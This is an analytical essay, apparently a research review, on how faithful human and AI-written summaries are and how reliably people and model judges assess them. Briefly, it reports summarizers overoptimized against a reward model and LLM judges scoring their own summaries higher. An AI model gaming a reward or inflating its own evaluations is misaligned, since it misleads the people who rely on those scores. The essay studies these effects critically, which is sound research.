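where r is the score the reward model gives a summary, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The summarizer then practiced writing summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original style.

Labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users about 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. A smaller model trained on preferences won 61% of its comparisons, while a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the references won 43%.

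That result was striking in 2020, but it didn't show that models could beat careful people. Reddit users write these summaries quickly and for free, and the labelers gave only 23% of them full marks for overall quality. The references for news were weak too. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave CNN/DailyMail's highlights 5.54 and the article's first three sentences 6.23. The three sentences won by a wide margin in 20 of 143 comparisons. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article.

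Preferences can still reward unfaithful summaries, because a choice between two summaries doesn't record the reason for it. A summary that reads well and covers more of the post can beat a more accurate one. The instructions for comparing summaries listed clarity above accuracy and told labelers to give more weight to items higher on the list.

Stiennon and colleagues illustrate the problem with one hard case. A woman planning her wedding is afraid that shopping for a dress will make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about her bridal party and about trying on dresses, although she never quite expressed the second doubt. The other mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. The researchers considered the first inaccurate and the second accurate but too narrow, yet four of the seven labelers chose the first. A reward model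 that fitted those votes exactly would score the inaccurate summary higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so the training data would usually not show such a split.

The reward model caught gross errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries, which are more likely to contain unsupported claims. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher less than two thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three quarters of the time. When the researchers pushed the summarizer too hard toward high scores, the summaries that an earlier reward model scored highest were eventually ones that people liked less.

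*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people give too little weight to factual errors in their overall preferences, and that they prefer more assertive text. It offers preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. A summarizer trained this way could easily overstate its source, for example by dropping a "may".

Newer work continues these practices. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses an AI model instead of people to choose between summaries, but the model's prompt defines coherence, accuracy and coverage in nearly the same words that OpenAI gave its labelers. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that rewards Norwegian news summaries for similarity to the reference summaries in a version of CNN/DailyMail. If a reference contains an unsupported claim, a summary could lose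 reward for leaving it out.

### Training on model-written summaries

Some developers now replace the human references altogether. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that standard references are too poor to learn from, because people generally prefer summaries by large language models. They had four small models summarize texts from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations. GPT-4o, a stronger model, then marked every unfaithful phrase. It found at least one in 43% of the 111,897 summaries. The rate ranged from 17% for the largest model on CNN/DailyMail to 83% for the smallest on SAMSum.

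Their baseline was a model trained only on the summaries without marked phrases. They tested three ways of also learning from the marked phrases. One of these, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each marked word, where p is the probability the model gives that word. This trains the model to make marked words less likely instead of more likely. If GPT-4o had marked the invented "Thursday" in the Microsoft headline, the penalty would be 0.43 for a model that gave the word a probability of 0.35, and 0.01 for one that gave it a probability of 0.01.

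Another method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then subtracts some of what the second copy learned. The third, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on marked words. It helped only slightly, and giving it more weight eventually left the models unable to write coherent text.

For the largest model on SAMSum, G-Eval's consistency score rose from 4.58 with the baseline to 4.75 with unlikelihood training and 4.76 with task vector negation. GPT-4o produced both these scores and the training labels, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent of the training, although AlignScore also improved. Huang and colleagues didn't measure coverage or copying, so these methods may have drawbacks that the scores don't show.

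Model-written references also contain different errors from those by journalists and doctors, who mostly add things they know. Models often misstate the source. In one SAMSum conversation, Robert agrees to pick up balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the store's address. The baseline model wrote that Robert would provide the address. The model with task vector negation got that right, but wrote that Pam also wanted help with shopping, cooking and cleaning.

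*TrueBrief* (2026) deliberately creates faulty summaries and trains a model to prefer faithful ones. This guarantees a supply of known errors, but Huang and colleagues argue that artificial errors often don't resemble real model errors.

Filtering out the real errors depends on the judge. Suppose 40 of 100 model-written summaries are unfaithful and the judge catches 30 of them. Of the 70 that remain, 10 (14%) are unfaithful, and the next model will learn to imitate them. If the same judge then scores that model, it will probably miss the same kinds of errors.

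## How well can people and models judge faithfulness?

An error rate for summaries is based on a judge's verdicts, so it includes the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half of the unfaithful summaries, the writer's measured error rate is half what it should be, while wrongly flagging faithful summaries raises it. These mistakes often affect people and models unequally, which makes them matter more when the two are compared.

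### What judges label

A judge can give one verdict on the whole summary, or label each sentence, claim or stretch of words. Whole-summary labels take the least work, and most benchmarks have only those. Labeling claims takes an extra step, because a person or, more usually, a model must first split the summary into separate statements.

Benchmarks then use different rules to turn the labels into a yes or no. Zhang and colleagues list the rules behind the AggreFact-CNN benchmark, which combines several older datasets. In one dataset, annotators scored summaries from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as faithful only if every annotator gave it a 5. In another, a summary counts as faithful if most annotators found no error. If one annotator in three sees an error, the summary fails under the first rule but passes under the second.

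Agreement between annotators also depends on the unit they label. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.85 for three people labeling summaries sentence by sentence, but only 0.27 and 0.23 for two other groups labeling whole summaries. Agreement is harder still to reach when people mark specific words. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), pairs of crowd workers marked errors in short "highlights" that a model had written from hotel descriptions. Only about a third of one worker's marks overlapped with the other's. When the type of error also had to match, the figure fell to between 10% and 22%.

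### Annotators can agree and still miss errors

Annotators who agree closely may all have overlooked the same errors. Subbiah and colleagues tested this with 96 model-written summaries of amateur short stories. Three freelancers labeled every sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them objected to the same sentence. By this standard, 63.5% of the summaries were faithful.

Three of the researchers then reviewed every summary and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They found 19 bad summaries that the freelancers had passed, but missed 11 that the freelancers had caught. In a third check, GPT-4 suggested possible errors, and three new workers accepted or rejected them. After the researchers merged all the results and threw out mistaken objections, only 37.5% of the summaries still counted as faithful. The freelancers had caught 35 of the 60 bad summaries, despite their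 kappa of 0.85.

The errors they missed were mostly small. In one story, a man turns the heroine down and his husband insults her, but the summary has the same man do both. Only the check with GPT-4's suggestions caught this.

The choice of annotators mattered even more. In an earlier trial, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged 97% of the summaries faithful, Upwork freelancers 64%, and the researchers 45%.

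Books are harder to check because few people will read a novel to label a summary. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read one or more of 26 recent novels. The readers spent about 11 hours per book checking the claims in five model-written summaries, and checked 3,158 claims across all the books. About half of the unfaithful claims that the researchers analyzed required indirect reasoning to refute. One reader said that for claims about an author's style, an accurate citation would be the whole book.

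Readers could also mark a claim as partly supported. They called 4.6% of GPT-4's claims unfaithful and another 16% partly supported, so the model's error rate was about 5% or about 21%, depending on whether partly supported claims count as errors.

### Do annotators apply the strict rule?

An annotator may also notice an error but accept the summary because most of it is right. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency "averaging bias". They tested whether the labels in four benchmarks follow the strict rule, under which one unsupported claim fails the whole summary.

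Zhang and colleagues had five open models judge each summary sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). The benchmarks have only one label per summary, so the researchers combined the sentence scores in two ways. They took either the minimum, which applies the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, or the mean, which gives partial credit. They then measured how strongly each combined score correlated with the human labels.

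If annotators follow the strict rule and the model makes no mistakes, the minimum always equals the human label, and the correlation is 1. The mean does slightly worse. Suppose every summary has M sentences and each sentence is independently faithful with probability p. The square of the mean's correlation with the strict label is then

M pᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + p + … + pᴹ⁻¹)

For three sentences and p = 0.9, the correlation is 0.95. If the mean matches the human labels at least as well as the minimum does, the annotators probably weren't following the strict rule.

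This test only works if the model judges are accurate enough. One false alarm in a three-sentence summary cuts the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67, so judge errors affect the minimum more. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the test works as long as the judge gets fewer than 17.5% of sentences wrong on AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and 50% on DiverSumm and HaluEval.

Each cell below gives the correlation for the minimum, then for the mean.

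| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

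The mean did better with all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but with only three of the five on each of the other two datasets. A weak signal doesn't rule out that annotators averaged, because in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

The two benchmarks with a clear signal are the least suitable for studying annotators. HaluEval's labels don't come from annotators. Its "faithful" summaries are CNN/DailyMail's references, and its "unfaithful" ones are deliberate distortions generated by ChatGPT, so the result probably reflects unsupported sentences in the references rather than averaging by annotators. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions rather than summaries, and 54% of the sentences that Zhang and colleagues reviewed there were fragments or otherwise unclear.

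The estimates of the judges' error rates are based on only 25 summaries per benchmark. All the estimates are below the limits. But on AggreFact-CNN, where the limit is 17.5%, the estimates range from 12% to 16%, and the upper ends of their confidence intervals range from 22% to 26%. The paper's text says that the intervals stay below the limits, but its table contradicts this.

The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labeled "faithful" even though all five judges had objected to something in them. In up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, they checked the sentences that all five judges had flagged.

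| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries to which all five judges objected | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

With samples this small, the true rate behind the 50% could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Some of the errors are dataset artifacts, such as a leftover invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. Others are real mistakes, such as a summary that put Barcelona six points clear when the article said the manager was six games away from winning the title.

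Zhang and colleagues also split sentences into smaller claims, using two other datasets in which people had labeled each sentence. In all ten comparisons, the mean again matched the human labels better than the minimum did. When they reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted but all five judges had faulted, they found real errors in 9. In one, the source says only that "the ayes have it", but the summary reports unanimous support. An annotator could easily accept this exaggeration because the vote did pass.

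Some benchmark labels are clearly too lenient, but the reason is less certain. An annotator who misses one bad sentence out of five gives the same label as one who notices it and decides to accept it. Either way, ranking automatic judges by how often they agree with these labels can reward a judge for being lenient too.

### Judges that flag too much or too little

A judge can fail by missing bad summaries or by flagging good ones. Its sensitivity, or catch rate, is the share of unfaithful summaries it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of faithful summaries it flags. (Some papers report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.)

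Judges differed widely on the same 96 summaries in STORYSUMM. The rates below follow from the published figures, assuming the merged labels are correct.

| Judge | Summaries called faithful | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, asked for a yes or no | 96% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, asked for a yes or no | 71% | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-4, checking claim by claim | 53% | 58% | 28% |
| MiniCheck, a small trained checker | 18% | 80% | 86% |
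| People helped by GPT-4's suggestions | 32% | 83% | 42% |

All these models are old, and newer ones are probably better judges. But the table shows why a catch rate means little on its own. MiniCheck caught 80% of the bad summaries but flagged an even larger share of the good ones. GPT-4's suggestions helped people find more real errors but also led them to report errors that weren't there.

Kim and colleagues had similar trouble with books. Their best judge, Claude 3 Opus, read the whole novel before judging each claim. Its F1 score for unfaithful claims, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 58%. If it had flagged as many claims as were unfaithful, 42% of its flags would have been wrong and it would have missed 42% of the errors.

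In the hotel study, GPT-4o marked far too many errors, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few but was usually right. When Schmidtová and colleagues told the models to be more lenient and showed them a correct highlight, the models marked more errors.

The people in that study were also unreliable judges. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed both attention checks, one of which was a highlight praising a Dubai hotel's views of the Hudson River. The company's experts reviewed a sample of the workers' marks and found no error in slightly over half. The workers did worse with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the text marked it as wrong.

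### Do model judges favor their own summaries?

Self-preference means a model rates its own output above other writers' when people consider them equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each model favored its own summaries, most strongly over human ones. But the human summaries were the datasets' references, which often contain claims the article doesn't support, so a judge could have had good reasons to prefer another summary.

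A judge might also choose its own bad summary because it is bad at judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* In cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to that rival. If the judge picks the substitute just as often, authorship can't be the reason. Across several tasks, this control accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. It accounted for all of it on news summaries, where GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary about half the time but chose other models' inferior summaries even more often.

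Other results on self-preference are mixed. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference, but it tested only one model as a judge of its own summaries and had no human ratings for comparison.

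For a human baseline, a general preference for model writing would be a bigger problem, because replacing the judge with another model wouldn't remove it. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models choose between human and model summaries of about 100 words each. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and they chose the model's more often when the two shared less wording. This held even for summaries by a model with only a billion parameters. But the prompt asked for the best summary, not the most faithful, and the human summaries again came from existing datasets. When people wrote summaries specifically for Liu and colleagues, model judges rated the human ones more faithful.

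People have biases about authorship too. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues asked 69 readers with machine learning expertise to rate abstracts by people and by a model. The readers couldn't reliably tell them apart, yet their guesses affected how clear and credible they found the text. Hiding the author from human judges makes sense, although they may still guess.

### How a judge can reverse a comparison

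Suppose that 5% of people's summaries and 10% of a model's are unfaithful. The judge catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. Of 1,000 human summaries, it flags 40 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones, so the measured error rate is 13.5%. In general,

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

For the model, that gives 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 17%. The model's error rate seems only about a quarter higher than people's, when it is really twice as high.

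Now suppose that people add more background knowledge than the model does, and that the judge often marks these additions as unfaithful even though the benchmark's rules allow them. The judge's false-alarm rate for human summaries then rises to 15%.

| Writer | True rate | False-alarm rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| People | 5% | 10% | 13.5% |
| People who add background knowledge | 5% | 15% | 18.25% |

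People now look worse than the model, although they make half as many errors. This reversal happens once the false-alarm rate for people passes about 13.7%. Testing more summaries wouldn't correct it, because that would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

The judge's objections are false alarms only because the rules allow background knowledge. If the rules required every claim to come from the source, the objections would be correct, and people's true error rate would be higher than 5%.

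Model judges can rank two models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology exam questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two model judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's.

### Correcting the measured rate

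If the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for the share of positive cases. This correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, has long been used to correct results from imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges.

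To estimate the two rates, careful people check a sample of summaries that the judge has also labeled. Suppose they check 400 human summaries and find 40 unfaithful and 360 faithful. The judge flagged 32 of the unfaithful ones (80%) and 54 of the faithful ones (15%). If it flagged 18.25% of the full set of human summaries, the corrected share of unfaithful summaries is (0.1825 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or 5%. The sample can have a larger share of unfaithful summaries than the full set, as it does here, provided the judge is equally accurate on both.

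Each kind of writer needs a separate sample. With the model's 10% false-alarm rate applied to people as well, the formula would still give people a higher error rate (11.8%) than the model (10%). In Fiedler's biology test, sharing one correction between the two models made the comparison worse, moving Gemma from 12.7 points behind to 33 points behind with the first judge.

The correction also needs a large sample of checked summaries. With these 400, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of others. The true rate for people could be anything from zero to just over 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so checking more good summaries would reduce it most.

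If the same people instead checked 400 randomly chosen summaries and ignored the judge, the margin would be only about 2 points. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected judge beats human checking alone only if the judge is very accurate, and that the advantage is greatest when about half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot conversations was accurate enough, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Careful summarizers make few errors, so a mediocre judge may add more noise than information.

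Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++. It starts with the error rate that people found in the checked sample, then adjusts it by how much more or less often the judge flags items in the full set than in the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

Both methods treat the human checkers' labels as correct. If Subbiah and colleagues had used their freelancers as the checkers, a perfect correction would have given an estimate of about 36% unfaithful summaries, compared with 62.5% under the merged labels.

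## Do people summarize news, fiction and law more faithfully than models?

Between 2022 and 2024, several studies reported that language models summarized news as well as people or better, and one declared research on summarization almost dead. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues tested much stronger models and concluded that people were still more faithful. The studies conflict partly because each used a different kind of human summary and partly because some didn't measure faithfulness.

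### The studies that favored models

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, gave crowd workers 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. Each article came with one summary by GPT-3 and two by models trained on standard datasets, and the workers picked the best and worst of the three. They chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, and the next most popular model's for 36% and 30%.

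Liu and colleagues list this study among those that found raters preferred models' summaries to people's, but the workers never saw a human summary. They also didn't rate accuracy separately, although they had instructions to check the facts and mark down errors.

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022), Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues tested whether 23 models gave a higher probability to an accurate summary of an article than to an inaccurate one, so they didn't compare models with human writers either. The accurate summaries were references from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, but the researchers first had to edit about 90% of the XSum references and 30% of the CNN/DailyMail ones to make them accurate. The study measured faithfulness rather than preference, but it is better evidence of the flaws in those references than of whether people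 or models write better summaries.

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, compared human and model summaries. They collected 50 new texts for each of five tasks and took the human summaries from the same kinds of sources that the older datasets used. Graduate students preferred the models' summaries in every task. In a separate experiment, annotators counted the sentences with unsupported claims in the human summaries and in GPT-4's. The numbers in parentheses are extrinsic additions, calculated from the published percentages.

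| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One news article | 13 (8) | 8 (4) |
| Several news articles | 62 (45) | 5 (2) |
| News, summarized in another language | 15 (5) | 16 (6) |
| Dialogue | 15 (8) | 5 (2) |
| Computer code | 46 (41) | 9 (3) |
| Total | 151 (107) | 43 (17) |

People wrote 108 more faulty sentences than GPT-4, and extrinsic additions accounted for 90 of that difference. Nobody had told the original writers to leave out outside knowledge, so most of the gap probably reflects how the researchers gathered the text. Excluding the task with several news articles, people made 27 intrinsic errors and GPT-4 made 23. These figures are counts, not rates, so whoever wrote longer summaries had more sentences to get wrong.

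The label "human" is doubtful for the row of Chinese summaries, because Google Translate produced them from the English references and a graduate student corrected them.

### Paying people to write summaries

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2024), judged the existing reference summaries too poor to represent human summarizers. Raters had scored them below most models' summaries, and showing a GPT-3 model five XSum references as examples cut its faithfulness score on XSum from 0.97 to 0.77. So the researchers hired six freelance writers to summarize 100 articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. Each summary took roughly 12 to 15 minutes.

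Raters judged whether each summary was faithful, yes or no. The freelancers' summaries averaged 0.93, the GPT-3 model's 0.98 and the old references 0.64. Most of the apparent human disadvantage therefore disappeared when people wrote summaries for the task.

The remaining five points are hard to interpret because the model's score came from an earlier round with shorter summaries. The summaries of BBC articles were only one sentence long, which left few chances for error. In its 50-word summaries, the model also copied stretches averaging 12 words, while the freelancers copied about two words at a time, and copying whole phrases makes a writer less likely to misstate them.

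Raters comparing summaries of nearly equal length split evenly between the human and model summaries in overall preference, but they hardly agreed with one another. One rater had written some of the human summaries in their own words, yet still preferred the model's summaries, which copied more from the source, 57% of the time.

*Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) also compared GPT-3 with newly written human summaries. Raters scored consistency with the source separately from fluency, coherence and relevance. GPT-3 beat nearly all the dataset's reference summaries on every measure but fell short of the new human ones. So on short news, careful people and a 2022 model performed about equally well, and which did better varied by study.

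### People against five newer models

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on Chinese web novels, groups of news articles, recorded research talks, European Union laws in 24 languages, and research papers rewritten as news. Crowd workers saw each of the 1,820 sources with one human summary and five model summaries, unlabeled and in random order. Three workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six.

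Human summaries ranked above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. This difference may explain some of the earlier results, which were based on a single overall preference.

However, raters judged faithfulness by whether every claim was factually accurate, and they could consult outside references for general knowledge. A summary could therefore get full marks even if it added true claims that weren't in the source, so the ratings measured factual accuracy more than fidelity to the source.

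The models might have seen the published human summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues also paid 81 people to write 120 new ones, 24 for each kind of text. The human lead on faithfulness grew in all five groups, from a range of 0.29–0.38 points to 0.32–0.45. They conclude that the models' exposure to the old summaries had made the human advantage look smaller than it was. But the new writers followed the same detailed prompt as the models, which the original writers had never seen, and that alone could have improved their scores.

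In a stricter test, four fact-checking programs split the published human summaries and the models' summaries into single claims and checked each against the source. The table shows the average share of claims that the programs found support for.

| Source text | People | Average of five models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | 0.789 |
| Several news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 | 0.763 |
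| Research talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | 0.748 |
| EU laws | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Research papers, rewritten as news | 0.689 | 0.741 | 0.752 |

People beat every model on four kinds of text and lost to every model on science news.

### When the models judged themselves

The five models also served as judges, using the same four scales. In the main analysis, Liu and colleagues excluded each model's scores for its own summaries. People won 70% to 95% of the comparisons. If model judges favor model prose, that bias would have helped the models, so it can't explain why people won.

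The human lead on faithfulness shrank when each model's verdict on itself counted too:

| Model | Human lead, self-scores excluded | Human lead, self-scores included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

These changes look small because each model supplies only one of the five verdicts. To raise its own average by 0.23 points, Claude must have scored its summaries about 1.15 points (5 × 0.23) higher than the other four judges did on average. For Kimi, the difference is 0.3 points. Some of this could be because the judge is lenient with all summaries, including its own.

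The lead switched between people and models only on coherence (for GPT-5.4 and Gemini) and conciseness (for GPT-5.4). Liu and colleagues infer that self-preference mostly affects scores for style. But the average change was largest for faithfulness, at 0.14 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other three criteria. People still led on faithfulness because their lead was larger to begin with.

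### Why science news came out backwards

The human summaries of research papers were news articles for general readers, and they added background that fails a check against the paper alone. When Liu and colleagues let the programs also search the web, the human score on science news recovered to about its level on the other datasets. People then led by 0.04 to 0.13 on average across all the texts. If they led by at least 0.04 on science news, web access must have raised the human score there by at least about 0.09 more than it raised the models' scores.

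Either true background information or a flaw in the search would produce that pattern. The human summaries in this dataset are published news articles, so a program that looks up a claim from one of them could easily find the same article, or another outlet's copy of it, and accept it as evidence. If a paper reports on 120 patients and the journalist writes 210, the search might find several pages with the wrong number. A model's newly generated summary has no copies online, so the search can't confirm its mistakes in this way.

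Liu and colleagues do not describe removing the published summaries from the search results. The same problem could affect the EU laws, whose official summaries are online, and the research talks, whose human summaries are the abstracts of published papers.

The 120 new summaries could have settled this because none of them was online. Running the programs with and without web access on the 24 new science summaries would show whether the recovery depends on finding the original article. But Liu and colleagues report only human ratings for the new summaries.

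The source-only results don't have this problem, because the programs couldn't search. If the human lead on novels, news, talks and laws isn't real, it must have another cause.

### Do people add context while models make things up?

Liu and colleagues write that people more often add outside information as deliberate context, while models more often fabricate it. They cite earlier work for this assumption but didn't test it by sorting a sample of additions from people and models into true and false. Such a test would show only which additions were true. The researchers would have to ask the writers whether the additions were deliberate, which would have been possible for the 81 people who wrote new summaries.

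The assumption is plausible for journalists, who have a reason to explain a paper to their readers, but less convincing for the models. A model that defines a technical term in a science summary is following its prompt, and the definition may well be correct. In summaries of the other texts, though, even a true addition broke the model's instructions.

In a case study, Liu and colleagues asked all five models to write an abstract for the paper itself, then marked eight errors. Some were inventions, such as a statistic that the researchers hadn't used. Others misstated the paper's content, such as "eight metrics" when there were seven.

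One of the eight may not be entirely an error. Gemini wrote that letting models judge themselves mainly inflated their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues marked this as backwards, but in their own data faithfulness changed the most and informativeness the least, so Gemini was wrong only about informativeness.

The human-written abstract wasn't checked in the same way. It states that people's summaries were more reliable "particularly for claims involving reasoning or synthesis", but the paper breaks its fact-checking scores down only by program, dataset, model and language, not by type of claim. Judged against the paper alone, the human abstract also seems to contain an unsupported claim.

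### How much of the gap is the checkers' mistake?

The source-only scores for the models' news summaries seem too low. The programs found support for only 74% to 76% of the claims by the 2026 models, which would mean that about a quarter were unsupported. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), who created the news dataset for *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, had people check summaries by older models sentence by sentence. These checkers judged 95.6% of GPT-4's sentences faithful, and 98.4% of those by the even older GPT-3.5, although a whole sentence should be less likely to pass than a single claim.

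The models probably didn't get that much worse in three years. The programs most likely rejected many claims that the articles supported. The prompts were also different, and the human checkers may have missed errors because each summary covered up to ten articles.

The comparison would be skewed if the programs wrongly rejected supported claims more often for one group than the other. Suppose that 97% of claims were supported for both people and models, and that the programs caught every unsupported one. If they also wrongly rejected 16% of people's supported claims and 23% of models', the scores would be about 0.81 and 0.75, almost exactly the published ones. Nobody measured the programs' false-alarm rates on these summaries, so a seven-point difference in those rates can't be ruled out.

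The prompt may explain the difference in the news summaries. It told models to describe how outlets framed the event and where they disagreed, and a claim about several articles at once is harder to match to a passage than a plain fact.

The models summarized research talks from the video and the transcript, with instructions to use the slides. But the programs had only the transcript, so they could count a number as unsupported even if a model had read it correctly off a slide.

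The human lead was also oddly similar for novels, news, talks and laws, at 6.3 to 6.5 points. If the lead reflects a real difference in faithfulness, people must be better than models by almost the same amount at four very different tasks. A simpler explanation would be that the checker is consistently harsher on model prose, though the similarity could be a coincidence.

The agreement among the four programs isn't very reassuring, because they all used GPT-5.4 to do the checking. GPT-5.4 also scored highest of the five models on four of the five kinds of text. It led by less than a point each time, so any bias toward its own summaries was probably small.

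### Who wrote the "human" summaries?

The published summaries came from very different processes, some of which involved AI. To build the collection of Chinese novels in *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) had several commercial models summarize each chapter. Annotators then selected the key events, rewrote them in their own words and merged them. When the chapter summaries conflicted, they used a model to find the relevant passages and made corrections by hand. A second person reviewed the merged summaries of the longer texts.

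This is a sensible way to summarize a long novel, but it isn't unaided human work. The models in the 2026 comparison had to summarize the whole text in one go. They may have scored lower only because going chapter by chapter, with a person in charge, works better.

The news dataset is more puzzling because its references are lists of questions and answers, not summaries. Huang, Laban and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate questions about each event and extract answers from the articles, and people then checked the results. Liu and colleagues say they took their human references from the original datasets, but they don't explain how these lists became a human-written summary. Without that explanation, the 0.816 for news can't count as a measurement of human writing.

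The human-written abstracts used for research talks were written to summarize papers, not the talks. That leaves the EU laws as the best match between the task and the published human text, since their official summaries were written to explain them.

### Time, length and effort

The 120 new summaries avoid most of these problems, if the writers obeyed the ban on AI tools. They are the study's best evidence that people can still be more faithful than models.

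The writers could put more effort into each summary than the models, though. They had up to two hours per text and could look things up, while the models wrote one draft of at most 1,024 tokens. Extra steps helped the models a little. In a test on 120 texts, the published human summaries won 68% of the comparisons on faithfulness when the models used the standard prompt, 65% when the models first listed the main claims and their evidence, and 64% when they checked and revised a draft. Nobody tested a model that could reread the source many times and look things up, which would be closer to what the writers did.

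Two hours may still have been too short for the novels. According to the prompt, the text may run to more than 100,000 Chinese characters. Reading that much in two hours means reading more than 800 characters a minute, which is faster than most people read. The raters faced the same difficulty, since they had to judge six summaries against a text that long. Their faithfulness scores for the novels agreed well, but the freelancers who worked for Subbiah and colleagues also agreed closely and still missed many errors in story summaries. The ratings for fiction are therefore less trustworthy than those for shorter texts.

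The published human summaries were also shorter than the models' relative to the source. That gave them an advantage in the ratings, where one unfaithful claim ruled out top marks, but not in the fact-checking scores, which are calculated as a share of claims.

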